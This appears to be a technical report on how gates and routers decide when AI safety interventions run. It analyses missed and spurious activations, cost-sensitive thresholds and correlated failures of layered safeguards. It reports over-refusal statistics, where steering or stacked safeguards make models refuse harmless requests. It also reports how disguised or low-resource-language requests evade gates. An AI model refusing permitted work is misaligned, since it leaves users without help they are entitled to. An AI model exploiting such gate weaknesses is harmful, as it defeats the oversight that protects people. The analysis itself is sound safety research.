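# Routing Errors in Conditional AI Safety Interventions

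## What conditional safeguards are and how a selector can err

A conditional safeguard is an AI safety intervention that runs only on some inputs. A public chatbot receives a few requests for malware or nerve agents among many about recipes, homework and spreadsheets, and its developers want safeguards to affect only the dangerous ones. They therefore add a selector, a component that examines each input and determines whether the safeguard runs. A selector is called a gate if it switches one intervention on or off, and a router if it chooses among several experts or models. Even a good safeguard has no effect on a harmful request if the selector fails to activate it.

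### Why developers make safeguards conditional

Leaving a safeguard on all the time, instead of applying it conditionally, can make a model refuse harmless requests. Activation steering, for example, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations while it runs, and a suitable vector makes the model more likely to refuse. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) added such a vector to a small Qwen model in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

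Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests or giving them degraded service, and choosing a better steering vector does not seem to fix it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, derived eleven refusal vectors from different kinds of prompt, some dangerous, others incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but steering along any of them had a similar effect, raising refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), several steering interventions at their default strength added 10 to 18 percentage points of refusals on benign test prompts. Some also lowered pass rates in coding and tool use, although scores in general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

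Cost is another reason to make safeguards conditional. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every conversation with a second language model about as capable as the first may double the cost of the service. Another reason is that some safeguards work by withholding ability. Anthropic protects its Claude Fable 5 model against misuse in biology by passing flagged requests to a less capable model, and at launch it flagged almost every biology question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because the misuse it feared could be catastrophic. Applying the same safeguard to all subjects would have amounted to not releasing the model.

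### One request, four stages

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to test whether their company's login page can withstand password guessing. Security questions like this are hard for a selector because a defender and an attacker may type nearly the same words. The request passes through four stages.

First, the selector reads a signal, which may be the text itself or the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its computation to what it received. The intermediate vectors are the activations, also known as hidden states. Different kinds of prompt leave different patterns in them, and reading them takes little extra compute because the model computes them anyway.

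Second, a classifier turns the signal into a score. The simplest classifier on activations is a linear probe. If $x_j$ is the activation for token $j$ and the request has $n$ tokens, the score is

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{T}x_j + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The averaging has a consequence that is easy to overlook: one dangerous sentence in a very long document barely moves the score.

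The third part is a threshold, $\tau$. If the login question scores 0.62, the safeguard runs with $\tau$ at 0.5 but not at 0.7. Mathematics alone doesn't determine which threshold is right. A lower one catches more harmful requests but also disturbs more harmless ones. Developers often collect benign requests and choose a threshold that keeps the gate's trigger rate, the share of inputs on which it fires, within a set limit on that collection. But the limit holds only for traffic that resembles the collection. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated prompts can differ considerably from what real users type, so the same threshold may produce a very different rate of false alarms in service. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to build or calibrate a selector and those it receives in use. When there are several options, a selector can rank them and choose the one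 with the highest score instead of using a threshold.

Fourth, a branch runs. The system adds the refusal vector, hands the request to another model, or answers as usual. Answering as usual is also a branch, and it is the right one for most requests.

### Three places where this happens

The first place for a selector is inside a single model, where a gate reads the activations and determines whether an intervention changes them. In the conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues, for example, a gate can implement a rule such as "if the input is about hate speech, refuse", so that the refusal vector is applied only in those conversations.

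Routers also sit inside some networks as part of their basic design. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, certain layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This saves computation. Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token; Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 and uses 8. *RouterInterp* (2026) sets out the standard arithmetic. The router multiplies the token's activation $x$ by a learned matrix and obtains one raw score $h_i$ for each of the $E$ experts. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

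$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j}}$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the largest $g_i$, a set $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

If four experts have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives them weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, the first two experts run and the other two contribute nothing. Many models rescale the surviving weights to sum to one, here to 0.73 and 0.27. Others skip that step, or replace softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert separately; *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) covers these variants. Some implementations pick the top experts before applying softmax. As *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes, this doesn't change which experts run, because softmax preserves the order of the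 scores. The cutoff after the $k$th expert is hard, so when two experts are nearly tied there, a tiny change in the input can swap one for the other.

This arithmetic becomes relevant to safety if some experts contribute more than others to a refusal or a harmful answer. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such experts by comparing how often each one runs on harmful requests that the model refuses with how often it runs on disguised versions of the same requests that the model answers.

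The third place for a selector is in front of whole models. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement that saves money by pairing a strong, expensive model with a weak, cheap one. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer and uses that model if the estimate reaches a threshold. A router can also serve safety. When a classifier on Fable 5 fires, a fallback model answers instead, and which fallback it is depends on the subject. When Anthropic wrote its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking went to Opus 4.8.

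This report treats all three kinds of selector as one problem because a shared vocabulary makes their failures easier to compare. But engineers did not build them to a common plan, and a repair for one kind may not work on another. A steering gate usually learns from examples with safety labels and makes one or a few decisions per request. An MoE router learns together with its experts, mostly to predict text and to spread the load evenly among them. It makes a new choice for every token in every MoE layer, and it has no "off" position, since $k$ experts always run. A router among models may read only text, and the systems it chooses between can differ in everything from training to price.

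### The kinds of error

A missed activation occurs when the selector leaves the safeguard off for an input that needs it. For example, if someone asks for working malware in a language that the selector's training data hardly covered, the score may stay below the threshold, and the model then answers as though it had no safeguard. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a gate that adds a refusal direction to the activations when the score is above the threshold and removes that direction when the score is below it. If this gate misses a harmful request, the model becomes less likely to refuse than it would be with no safeguard.

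The opposite error is a spurious activation, where the safeguard runs on an input that does not need it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives everyday examples from a classifier that monitors a model's output, including "coke" meaning the drink and "kill the lights". Subjects far from anything dangerous can also trigger a gate. When Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried an existing steering gate on ordinary mathematics problems in *ALTSTEER*, many fell in the region where the gate fires. The triggering text may not come from the user, since Anthropic's classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory. Some spurious activations are deliberate. Anthropic describes a safety margin in which it blocks content that is very likely benign, so a count of false alarms includes these intentional blocks as well as the selector's mistakes.

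A selector with more than two options can choose the wrong branch. For example, suppose a hospital technician asks about malware on a blood analyser. If the biology classifier fires and the hacking classifier does not, the selector correctly intervenes but sends the request to a fallback model meant for a different danger. In an MoE layer, every routing error is a wrong branch, because the layer leaves out a useful expert only by running another in its place.

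A selector can also err by acting too late. Chatbots display their answers as they produce them, and an answer can turn dangerous halfway through. Lenin and colleagues mention a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts into a synthesis route after several paragraphs. A check that waits for the complete answer runs after the user has read it. Systems such as *Kelp* (2025) therefore compute a risk score at every token and stop the output when the score crosses a threshold. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues tested their own guard of this type on 813 unsafe responses. It fired on time in 92.6% of them, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. "On time" meant by the end of the sentence that human or machine annotation marked as unsafe, so even an on-time stop could let most of that sentence through.

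A guard that acts sooner will cut off some good answers. For example, an answer that opens with "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could turn out to be a refusal, a textbook overview or a recipe. As a compromise, Lenin and colleagues' guard fires on a single token that it rates at least 97.5% likely to be unsafe, or on two in a row that it rates at 70% or more.

Finally, the branch can be inadequate even when the selector is right. A system may correctly flag a request for help in making toxic gas from cleaning products, then reply "I can't answer that" without warning which products not to mix. Kwon and colleagues found that such stock refusals were common among existing steering methods. The branch can also be too weak. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, removed a faulty gate from a small experimental model and applied the intervention to every input, but the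 model's behaviour still fell well short of the target, so even a perfect selector would not have been enough.

### Why selector errors stay hidden

Selector errors can be hard to notice because the language model still returns fluent prose, whereas a program that calls the wrong function often crashes. After a missed activation, the user gets the answer that the unprotected model would have given, with no sign that a safeguard exists. In Xun's experiment, the gate never fired on the held-out cases that needed it, and the pipeline behaved exactly like the base model. Some products tell users when a safeguard intervenes. Anthropic, for example, shows a notice when Fable 5 hands a request to another model. Such notices reveal spurious activations but not missed ones, and a user who has just obtained forbidden help has little reason to report it.

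Routing faults unrelated to safety show how easily people misread the symptoms. In August 2025, the component that switched ChatGPT users between models broke down. Sam Altman said that "GPT-5 seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), and users blamed the model for the selector's fault. That same month, a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. It was one of three overlapping bugs whose effects at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The company's evaluations did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, as Anthropic explained in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025).

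Selector errors can also go unnoticed because of how teams test interventions. To find out whether a refusal vector works, a team will usually apply it to a set of harmful prompts and count the refusals. This measures how the model behaves when the vector is always applied. Because the test never runs the selector, it doesn't measure how often the selector would have applied the vector.

Testing the selector by itself is better, but the usual measure, AUROC, can mislead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If a change to the model raised every score by 0.1, AUROC would stay the same, but harmless requests that used to score just under the threshold would now trigger the safeguard. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports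 that after benign updates to real models, the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold shifted while AUROC barely changed, and that a check relying on AUROC missed most of the failures.

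## How selector errors limit the protection a safeguard gives

The protection that users get depends on both the safeguard and its selector, and some simple arithmetic shows how much each one matters.

### The safe-response rate

Consider only the inputs that need protection, and suppose the safeguard is a single intervention behind a gate. The gate's recall, $r$, is the share of these inputs on which it fires. Let $e$ be the share of responses that are safe with the intervention on, and $b$ the share that are safe with it off. Developers also train models to refuse, so $b$ is usually above zero. Since a share $r$ of the inputs gets the intervention and the rest do not, the overall share of safe responses is

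$$S = r\,e + (1-r)\,b$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, if $r$ is 0.90, $e$ is 0.99 and $b$ is 0.40, then $S$ is 0.891 + 0.040 = 0.931. Of the remaining 0.069, 0.060 comes from inputs that the gate missed and 0.009 from failures of the intervention. A team that tested the intervention alone would see 99% and might work on the last 1%, but a perfect intervention would raise $S$ only to 0.940. Raising the gate's recall to 0.95, with $e$ still at 0.99, would raise $S$ to 0.9605.

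Improving the intervention sometimes helps more than improving the gate. Raising $e$ by one percentage point adds 0.90 of a point to $S$, while raising $r$ by one point adds $e - b$, or 0.59 of a point. The gate matters more in this example because $r$ can still rise by ten points and $e$ by only one. If the model responded safely 95% of the time without the intervention, $S$ would be 0.986 with the same gate.

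At $r = 0$, the formula reduces to $S = b$, the unprotected model's safe rate. Xun's gate had $r = 0$ because it never fired on the held-out cases that needed it. For the steering gate that removes the refusal direction when its score is low, $b$ is lower than the untouched model's safe rate.

The formula assumes that $e$ and $b$ do not depend on which inputs the gate catches. A team would normally measure them by running the whole test set twice, once with the intervention always on and once with it always off. The resulting averages are accurate for both the caught and the missed inputs only if the gate misses inputs roughly at random.

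### Rare harms and false alarms

$S$ leaves out harmless requests, which make up nearly all the traffic. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful, and that the gate has 90% recall and fires on 2% of harmless requests. It fires correctly on 900 harmful requests and spuriously on 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of activations that are correct, is 900 out of 20,880, or about 4.3%.

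Better recall would barely raise precision. A gate that caught all 1,000 harmful requests would have a precision of 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% without changing recall would raise precision to 31%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. It assumes a million log records a day, 20 of them affected by two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

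Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms that were often false. But an automatic gate keeps intervening however often it is wrong, so the burden falls on users with harmless requests.

### When intervening is worth its cost

Whether 19,980 spurious activations are too many depends on the harm the safeguard prevents and what it does when it activates. In the illustration, the unprotected model would respond unsafely to 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests and the protected system to 69. The safeguard therefore prevents 531 unsafe responses, with about 38 spurious activations for each one prevented. That ratio could be acceptable if the danger is a nerve agent and the fallback model is nearly as good as the first one, but it looks too high if the danger is mild rudeness and the safeguard refuses outright.

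A selector can make the same comparison for a single input. Let $p$ be the probability that the input needs protection, $C_{fp}$ the cost of a spurious activation and $C_{miss}$ the cost of an unsafe response. Intervening has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{fp} + p\,(1-e)\,C_{miss}$, because the intervention sometimes fails. Leaving the safeguard off has an expected cost of $p\,(1-b)\,C_{miss}$. Intervening is the cheaper choice when $p$ is above

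$$t = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{miss}\,(e-b)}$$

Suppose an unsafe response is 200 times as bad as a spurious activation, with $e$ and $b$ as before. Then $t$ is 1/(1 + 200 × 0.59), or about 0.0084, and the safeguard should run even on a request that is 99% likely to be harmless. Anthropic's deliberate blocking of content that is very likely benign fits this reasoning. If the intervention were weak, with $e$ at 0.50, the threshold would rise to about 0.048, and the safeguard should run less often because it would prevent fewer unsafe responses while causing the same annoyance.

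The rule applies a general principle from Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though the less probable case were true. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The factor $e - b$ appears because a correct detection can have its own cost, which Ling and Sheng (2008), *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, list as a separate entry in the cost table. Elkan also requires that a wrong label cost more than a right one, so for a safeguard $e$ must exceed $b$. If it doesn't, the best policy is never to intervene.

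All this needs $p$ to be a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Developers may train a gate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, although harmful requests are rare in service. Elkan derives a correction for this. For a score $s$ that is a correct probability on balanced data, and a real share $\pi$ of harmful inputs, it amounts to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

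If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a request that scores 0.90 has only about a 0.9% probability of being harmful, just above the threshold of 0.84%. The login question that scored 0.62 has a probability of about 0.16%, so the safeguard should stay off. The threshold corresponds to a gate score of about 0.89. This correction is valid only if the harmful and harmless requests in service each resemble those in training, and only their proportions have changed.

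Ling and Sheng describe a method that does not need accurate probabilities. It tries different thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total error, weighted by severity. The scores only have to rank inputs correctly. But the examples still need a realistic mix of harmful and harmless inputs, because doubling the share of harmful inputs has the same effect on the decision as doubling the severity of missing one.

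### Rejecting and deferring

The idea of letting a classifier pass on some cases is much older than language models. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a classifier accepts its most probable answer only if the probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the case, perhaps for a person to examine. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate, which a designer can use to work out how many errors a given amount of rejection removes.

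Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities it uses are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A safety gate could similarly use different thresholds for biology and hacking, since its classifier may be overconfident about only one of them.

When a designer can't quantify how bad a rejection is, they can instead limit how often the classifier rejects, which makes sense if whoever handles the rejected cases has limited capacity. Alternatively, they can set a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier answers, and have it answer as many as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) puts the selective classification approach of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) in this second category. They took an already trained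 classifier and looked for the rejection threshold that meets a target error rate.

A fixed price for rejection ignores what happens to the case afterwards. A fallback model can fail too, and handing it a request that it will answer badly achieves nothing. Research on learning to defer deals with this by including the quality of the second decision-maker. According to *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023), the first such framework appeared in 2018 and built the human expert's decision into the cost. Mozannar and Sontag followed with a training loss in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). Their loss is consistent, which means that a system that minimised it perfectly would also make the best possible decisions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives it in a form that treats deferring as one more class, $\bot$:

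$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{I}[m = y]\,\log q_{\bot}$$

Here $q_y$ and $q_\bot$ are the softmax probabilities of the correct answer $y$ and of deferring, and $m$ is the expert's answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise, so training rewards deferral only when the expert is right.

In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) apply similar reasoning to a router that chooses between a cheap model and GPT-4. They count a query as unsafe for the cheap model only if that model gets it wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. If both would fail, the router's choice makes no difference. This is $e - b$ applied one query at a time. They give a statistical guarantee for the threshold and also calculate in advance how well a router must discriminate. The rate at which it sends safe queries to the cheap model must exceed the rate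 for unsafe ones by a certain ratio, which depends on how common safe queries are. With Mixtral-8x7B on school mathematics, and a tolerance of 30% bad hand-offs, a ratio of 1.28 was enough. With a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on general-knowledge questions, and a tolerance of 20%, the ratio had to be 10.92, which they consider practically impossible. The gate in the base-rate illustration has a ratio of 45 (90% to 2%), but it would need 999 for half its activations to be correct.

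### When layers fail together

In practice, a gate misses some kinds of harmful request more often than others. A request in a rare language or an elaborate disguise is harder for the gate, and often for the model and the fallback too. The invented figures below keep the earlier averages but divide harmful requests into two kinds.

| | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All |
|---|---|---|---|
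| Share of harmful requests | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Gate misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Unsafe with the safeguard off | 56% | 96% | 60% |
| Unsafe with the safeguard on | 0% | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that the gate misses a request and the model then answers it unsafely in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6.0% of cases. Calculating the rate separately for plain and disguised requests raises it to 7.8% and lowers $S$ from 0.931 to about 0.918. The system responds safely to 97% of plain requests but only 43% of disguised ones, so an attacker who always uses the disguise would get an unsafe response 57% of the time. A better gate would not prevent unsafe responses to all the requests it now misses, because 0.55% of all requests would defeat both the gate and the fallback. This is five and a half times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the averages.

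For any two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \text{Cov} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The covariance term is positive if the layers tend to miss the same inputs, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. This term can matter a great deal. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

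Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which the teams work independently but some inputs are harder for everyone. The chance that two programs both fail is then the variance in difficulty across inputs plus the square of the average failure rate. In a made-up example, programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the model gives 0.37%, about 110 times as many. Programs written by deliberately different methods can do better. They can even fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided one method copes well where the other struggles. Littlewood and colleagues saw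 no way to justify assuming this in a real application.

Layers can still be worth having when their failures are correlated. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that the review describes, 27 versions of a program ran on a million test cases. Versions failed together clearly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but systems of three versions that needed two to be correct were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

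AI safeguards show both patterns. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested gates that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run, using 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a $\rho$ of about 0.43. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Yang found no sign that rule and judge errors were correlated but could not establish independence, and no attacker adapted to the gates. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and other areas they did not target. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth when Yang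 counted referrals to a human as misses, but it caught nothing new for a system that already had three judges.

Estimates of a layered system's protection can be too optimistic even when they account for measured overlap between the layers' failures. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked six safeguards around the small model Vicuna-7B, first separately and then together. In the separate attacks, 47% of harmful behaviours got past all six safeguards, but 57% got past the assembled system. Most of the association between the safeguards' failures came from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others, whatever the defence. Separate tests also underestimated how often the system would refuse harmless requests. With a seventh safeguard added, at least one layer refused 60 of 100 benign prompts when each ran alone, while the full system refused 83, including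 23 that no layer had refused alone.

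## Gates that switch activation steering on and off

Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) in 2024, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer steering gates.

### How CAST works

CAST uses two vectors in each layer. Steering adds the behaviour vector, in this case to make the model refuse. CAST uses the condition vector only to test the prompt. This vector points in the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

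To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and combined each with 100 openings typical of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. Each pair shares an instruction, so the difference in activations should reflect refusal and not the subject. For the condition vector, a language model wrote 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in total, and the team paired each prompt with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over the opening phrase for the behaviour vector and over the whole prompt for the condition vector. They then centred the averages and took the first principal component, the direction in which the averages vary most, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

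When a prompt arrives, CAST computes

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c\,h)\big)\,\alpha\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $c$ the condition vector, $v$ the behaviour vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_c\,h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the side of the threshold $\theta$ that turns steering on, and 0 otherwise. In practice the team also passes the projection through the squashing function tanh to make the gate more predictable.

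Suppose $h$ is (3, 4) and $c$ is (1, 0). The projection of $h$ onto $c$ is (3, 0), and its similarity to $h$ is 0.6. If $h$ were (−3, 4), the similarity would also be 0.6. Without the tanh, the test reduces to the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. A high score therefore means that the prompt has a large component along the condition vector, in either direction, and harmful prompts may score higher or lower than other prompts.

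Lee and colleagues use a program that tries every layer in the first half of the network, a range of thresholds and both firing sides ("above" and "below"). It keeps the combination with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on the training prompts. The chosen settings vary a great deal between models. For Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires if the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048, and for Zephyr if the similarity at layer 2 is above 0.558. A "below" rule fires on any prompt with little component along the condition vector, which could include kinds of prompt that neither training set contained. The search also uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the chosen threshold suits traffic in which half the requests are harmful.

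CAST tests the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate fires, CAST adds the behaviour vector at the chosen later layers for every token of the answer. A wrong decision therefore affects the whole answer, and CAST cannot reverse it partway through.

Developers can combine several conditions so that, for example, a model refuses prompts that are about hate speech or ask for a legal opinion. They can also reverse the comparison, so that a health assistant refuses everything that is not about health. Reversal worked better for subjects far from the others in meaning. For example, restricting a model to hate speech made it refuse other subjects more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions did.

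### The original test

Lee and colleagues tested the gate on seven models, all now old, using 450 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. None of these prompts had been used to build the vectors. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful: off | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: off | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
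|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

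Always-on steering made most of the models nearly useless, and the gate prevented almost all of that damage. These refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how often the gate was right. Solving $S = re + (1-r)b$ for $r$, counting refusals as safe responses, gives a recall between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first six models, so the gate missed roughly one harmful prompt in five. The same calculation on the harmless prompts gives false alarm rates from 0.3% to 7%. For the larger Qwen, the formula gives a recall above 1 because the gated model refused slightly more harmful prompts than the always-steered one. The formula does not allow for that, so the other estimates are approximate too.

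The test was also fairly easy, because the harmless prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, and the harmful training examples were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench prompts. The definition of refusal was broad, covering any response that a classifier labelled as a refusal or that contained a word from a list including "sorry", "harmful" and "illegal". A compliant answer that mentioned in passing that something was illegal would have counted as a refusal, with or without steering.

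### Gates on unfamiliar prompts

In 2026, Kwon and colleagues compared three gates on Llama-3.1-8B, using data they had not used to build the gates. For the first, CAST, they ran the original search, which gave layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. The second, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with a harmful prototype and a harmless one. The third, from their own steering method, ALTSTEER, measures how well the activations align with a refusal direction. They built the last two from harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct and harmless prompts in Alpaca. They tested all three on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500) and on harmful requests (AdvBench and JailbreakBench).

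The two older gates failed in opposite ways. CAST's threshold fired on many of the mathematics questions, while Latent Guard left many of the adversarial harmful prompts alone. ALTSTEER's signal separated the two groups more cleanly. Kwon and colleagues show this as plotted distributions of scores, without error rates, but the cost of CAST's spurious activations is plain from the model's answers:

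| Share of correct answers (%) | Llama-3.1: MATH500 | Llama-3.1: GSM8K | Qwen2.5: MATH500 | Qwen2.5: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.8 | 74.6 | 47.2 | 82.9 |
| CAST | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 32.2 | 74.3 | 48.0 | 83.2 |

The models always generated the most probable next token, so any question on which the gate did not fire should have received the same answer as without steering. CAST's gate on Llama must therefore have fired on at least 74% of the GSM8K questions, and probably on nearly all of them. Its false alarm rate was at most about 7% on the Alpaca prompts in the original test, so this is a severe case of distribution shift.

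Kwon and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals, so their comparison calls for some caution. It shows what happens when nobody anticipates a type of harmless input. A developer who expected mathematics questions could add some to CAST's harmless examples and repeat the search, but the experiment does not show how CAST would then perform.

### A gate based on refusal instead of harm

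ALTSTEER's gate tests whether the model is inclined to refuse, which is different from testing whether the prompt is harmful. For the full method, Kwon and colleagues sampled 2,500 examples from a dataset called BeaverTails and divided the harmful prompts into those that the unsteered model refused and those that it answered. The refusal vector $r_l$ at layer $l$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Since both groups are harmful, the vector should depend less on the subject of a prompt. To score a prompt, the gate takes the activation $h_l$ at its last token, computes the cosine with $r_l$ in each layer, and averages the $L$ results:

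$$s = \frac{\cos(h_1, r_1) + \cos(h_2, r_2) + \dots + \cos(h_L, r_L)}{L}$$

The gate fires if the score is above zero. A positive average means that the activations point towards refusal, and a negative one means that they point away from it, so zero is a natural threshold and nobody has to search for one.

This gate had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.96 on Llama-3.1, and a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.99 on Qwen2.5. About 39% of the test inputs were harmful, so these figures imply false alarm rates of about 2.1% and 0.6%. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, precision would fall to about 3.5% on Llama-3.1 and 12% on Qwen2.5.

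The gate averages over layers to reduce false alarms. A gate that used only the last layer had higher recall on both models (0.89 and 0.85) and better overall accuracy, but more false alarms. A gate that used only the layer where steering takes place fired on every input to Qwen2.5, harmful or not.

Kwon and colleagues also tried thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero gave the best accuracy on both models. On Qwen2.5, raising the threshold to 0.1 cut recall to 0.59 and raising it to 0.2 cut recall to 0.01, while lowering it to −0.1 cut precision to 0.41, so a threshold of zero works well only if the scores don't shift by as much as 0.1.

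In a second check, they preceded each of 200 harmful requests with a harmless question on a related subject and the model's reply. The gate fired on 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% when each request came alone. This is mildly reassuring, but the conversations were only two turns long, and the first turn was not written to mislead the gate.

A more basic limitation of this kind of gate is that it fires when the model already leans towards refusing, so it is likely to miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer. The refusal rates are consistent with this. On BeaverTails, ALTSTEER left Llama-3.1's refusal rate almost unchanged, at 73.8% compared with 74.9% without steering, while CAST raised it to 83.2%. On JailbreakBench, the rate was 93% without steering, 92% with ALTSTEER and 100% with CAST.

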